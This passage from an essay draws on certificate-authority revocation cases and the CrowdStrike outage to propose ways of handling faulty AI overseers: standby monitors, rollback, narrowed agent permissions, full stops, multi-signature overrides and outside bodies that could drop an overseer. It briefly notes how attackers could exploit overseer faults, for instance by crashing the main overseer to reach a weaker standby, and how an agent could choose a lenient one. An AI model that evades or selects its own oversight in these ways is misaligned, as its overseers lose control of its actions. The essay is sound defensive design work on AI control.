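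Strict revocation has clear drawbacks here. GoDaddy fixed the problem by changing the document, so the replacement certificates presumably carry the same policy information as the revoked ones. False alarms also teach people to click through warnings, which Google listed in 2017 as a downside of sudden removals. If any slip in a policy document can trigger a mass revocation, CAs will be tempted to write vague documents. Microsoft's CA also missed the five-day deadline after what Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* describes as a copy-and-paste typo.

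A CA that may decide which breaches matter has a financial reason to call them all minor, and supporters of strict revocation can cite Entrust as an example. A fixed rule also shows whether a CA can act quickly in a real emergency. GoDaddy failed to do so in 2021, when it left about 310,000 certificates unrevoked more than five days after learning that their private keys were exposed, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* (2021).

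Customers can also be unprepared. In 2024, DigiCert had to replace 83,000 certificates because it had left an underscore out of a domain check. SecurityWeek reported that operators of critical infrastructure asked for more time, and Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* records a delay after talks with root programmes.

CAs can practise revoking certificates without harming anyone. Mozilla requires annual rehearsals, and Let's Encrypt (2026) ran one by pretending it had missed a rule change and revoking the affected certificates on its test system. This doesn't show whether real customers could replace their certificates in time, but it weakens the argument for using harmless errors as drills. Wilson (2025), in *Mozilla News*, outlined a proposal to separate unsafe keys and wrong identities from administrative faults, and to handle benign cases better. That seems right, provided the CA must still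 report every breach publicly and someone other than the CA decides how to classify it.

An overseer could have the same kind of fault if its public log entry contained the wrong hash for a good policy file. But a secret change to the file would produce the same mismatch, so a tool server should restrict the agent until somebody has explained the difference, and only then treat it as a clerical error.

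### Four responses to a faulty overseer

A website that loses one CA can buy a certificate from another, but an AI agent that loses its only overseer either stops or runs without oversight. A bad overseer may be much better than none. For example, removing the first version of auto mode without a substitute would have let through all overeager actions instead of 17% of them. But attackers who learn of a specific fault will target it, and the overseer's average performance will then be a poor guide to how well it stops them.

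The company could switch to a standby overseer, which should have a different design because a second copy of the same model would probably repeat the fault. For example, the standby for a language model could be a fixed list of commands known to be safe. The company could measure the standby's error rate in advance by running it on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. A strict standby would be tolerable for days but not months. If it wrongly blocked 1% of sound actions, an agent that needed 200 approvals would get through a session without a wrongful block only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The standby must also be at least as strict as the main overseer about irreversible actions, or an attacker could crash the main overseer to get the weaker one.

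Another response is to return to an earlier version. The log of configurations shows exactly what was running before, and attestation can confirm that the server has gone back to it. To find a version without the fault, the company can take a case that the overseer got wrong, rerun it on the version halfway back through the log, and keep halving the range. With 1,000 logged versions, that takes about ten tests, if the fault stayed in every version after it first appeared. But older versions lack later repairs. Going back to the Fable 5 classifier from before its update would have allowed the technique that the update blocked to work again, so the company should test any old version against every fault it has fixed since.

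The company could reduce what the agent may do instead of changing the overseer. If OpenAI had withdrawn Codex's reviewer and confined the agents to the sandbox, about 93% of the actions in its sample could still have gone ahead. The share of work finished would probably be lower, because one blocked action can hold up a whole task. For misuse classifiers, the equivalent is to send every request on an affected topic to a weaker model, as Anthropic already does with requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag.

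Stopping an agent completely is the safest response when it could do serious harm, but it is also the most disruptive. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's records could lose data, so designers need to give long tasks safe stopping points.

Narrowing the overseer's permissions looks like the best immediate response in most cases, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. The company can then decide whether to bring in the standby or an older version.

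### Who may trigger each response

One person should be able to restrict an agent quickly, and it should take several to loosen the restrictions. A mistaken restriction costs some working time, while a mistaken loosening may cause permanent harm. A company could divide the powers like this:

| Response | Who can trigger it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standby overseer | An automatic check, when the main overseer goes silent or fails a planted test; any engineer on duty | Two engineers from different teams |
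| Earlier version | Two people, one from outside the team that built the overseer | Two people, on the same terms |
| Narrower permissions | Any engineer on duty; an outside auditor; a customer, for its own agents | The several-person group described below |
| Full stop | Any engineer on duty; a customer, for its own agents | The same several-person group |

The agent must not be able to choose any of these, or it could pick the more lenient overseer. A disgruntled employee could abuse the power to stop agents, but each use would leave a signed record. A stop could also lapse after a few hours unless a second person confirmed it, and the agent would then resume with narrow permissions instead of its normal ones.

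### An emergency override that stays visible

An overseer sometimes blocks an urgent action. For example, it may stop an agent from shutting down a compromised server because it treats every shutdown as sabotage. If staff have no official way to bypass the overseer, they will build their own.

Even authorized overrides can go unnoticed if no one reviews the records. Symantec's systems flagged certificates that broke the rules, but employees at CrossCert, one of its partners, could override the flags, and some of the misissued certificates got through that way. The system recorded the overrides, but according to Mozilla, Symantec had no process for reviewing those records.

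An overseer's override could require signatures from several people in different departments, so that no single manager can order it. Suppose seven people hold keys and each is out of reach 20% of the time, independently of the others. If three must sign, too few will be reachable about 0.5% of the time. If five must sign, that rises to about 15%, which is too high for emergencies. Three of seven is a reasonable compromise, though an attacker would need to steal only three keys.

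The signatures on an override should cover one exact action or a short list of exact actions, and they should expire within the hour. If the tool server also requires a log receipt for overrides, the signers can overrule the overseer but can't hide that they did. Someone who reports to none of the signers should review each override within a day, and the company should publish a monthly count of overrides. If staff use the override 40 times a month, the overseer's policy is probably wrong and the company should change it openly.

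An order that only stops or restricts an agent needs no receipt from the log in advance. If it did, anyone who could block the connection to the log could keep a dangerous agent running.

### When the protection causes the outage

On 19 July 2024, a failure in Falcon, the security company CrowdStrike's software for detecting intrusions, showed that a protective program with deep privileges can do more damage than most attackers. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

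That morning CrowdStrike sent out a new file of detection rules. The rules required 21 inputs, but the installed program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed. An automated check should have rejected the file, but it also had a bug. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, including machines at airlines and hospitals.

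CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This didn't help most of the computers that had already crashed, because they crashed again on restarting, before they could reliably download the fix, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. An AI company can avoid this problem by making sure the switch for removing an overseer doesn't run through the overseer or depend on the servers the overseer uses.

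CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent rule files to everyone at once to counter new attacks quickly. If it had sent this file to 1% of computers first and taken just as long to notice the crashes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have waited an hour or two for the new rules, which seems a small drawback except during a fast-moving attack. CrowdStrike later introduced staged release for these files.

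A company can change an overseer's policy in minutes without touching the program, much as it can change a rule file. Staged release would quickly expose a policy that crashed the overseer or blocked everything, because the first users would complain. A policy that approved too much would draw few complaints, so the company would need to run planted tests at each stage before moving to the next.

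### Who could dismiss an AI overseer

An AI developer usually appoints its own overseer, runs it and judges its performance. Anthropic can replace Fable 5's classifiers whenever it likes, but no outside body can replace them while the model stays in service. If the developer decides that a fault is tolerable, nobody else can withdraw trust from the overseer as Google and Mozilla did from Symantec.

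Root programmes aren't perfectly independent either. By April 2017, Google and Apple were the only remaining customers running their own intermediate CAs under a Symantec programme. Google's removal plan exempted a small number of independently run and audited CAs, apparently including these. Google may have had good security reasons for the exemption, but it also had a stake in the decision. The arrangement was tolerable because Mozilla kept a separate list, argued about it in public and could have reached a different decision.

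Business customers could fill part of this role. An administrator can turn off Claude Code's auto mode, and a large customer could threaten to leave. But each customer sees only its own share of the failures, and a customer that benefits from a lenient overseer has little reason to object.

The operators of services that agents act on are in a stronger position. Payment networks, email providers and code-hosting sites are relying parties, as browsers are, and bad approvals harm them. Each could keep a list of overseers whose approvals it accepts for irreversible actions. To keep its overseer on the list, a developer would have to keep a public log, report failures within a fixed time and allow outside tests. If a payment network dropped an overseer, the agents it oversees could still prepare payments, but a person would have to confirm each one. Several lists with different owners would be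 better than one because each would be a check on the others, as Mozilla's list was on Google's.

This wouldn't work for misuse classifiers, because a chatbot's answers go straight to the user. Cloud platforms that resell models could refuse to carry one with a failing classifier, but the largest platforms also own stakes in AI developers. That leaves governments. The US export controls on Fable 5, imposed over a gap in its safeguards, are the nearest thing so far to a root programme's decision. But the government had no way to act against the classifier alone, so users lost access to the whole model. Until customers can pair a model with someone else's overseer, every such decision will be at least as disruptive as immediately removing Symantec would have been in 2017, which Google thought too risky to attempt.
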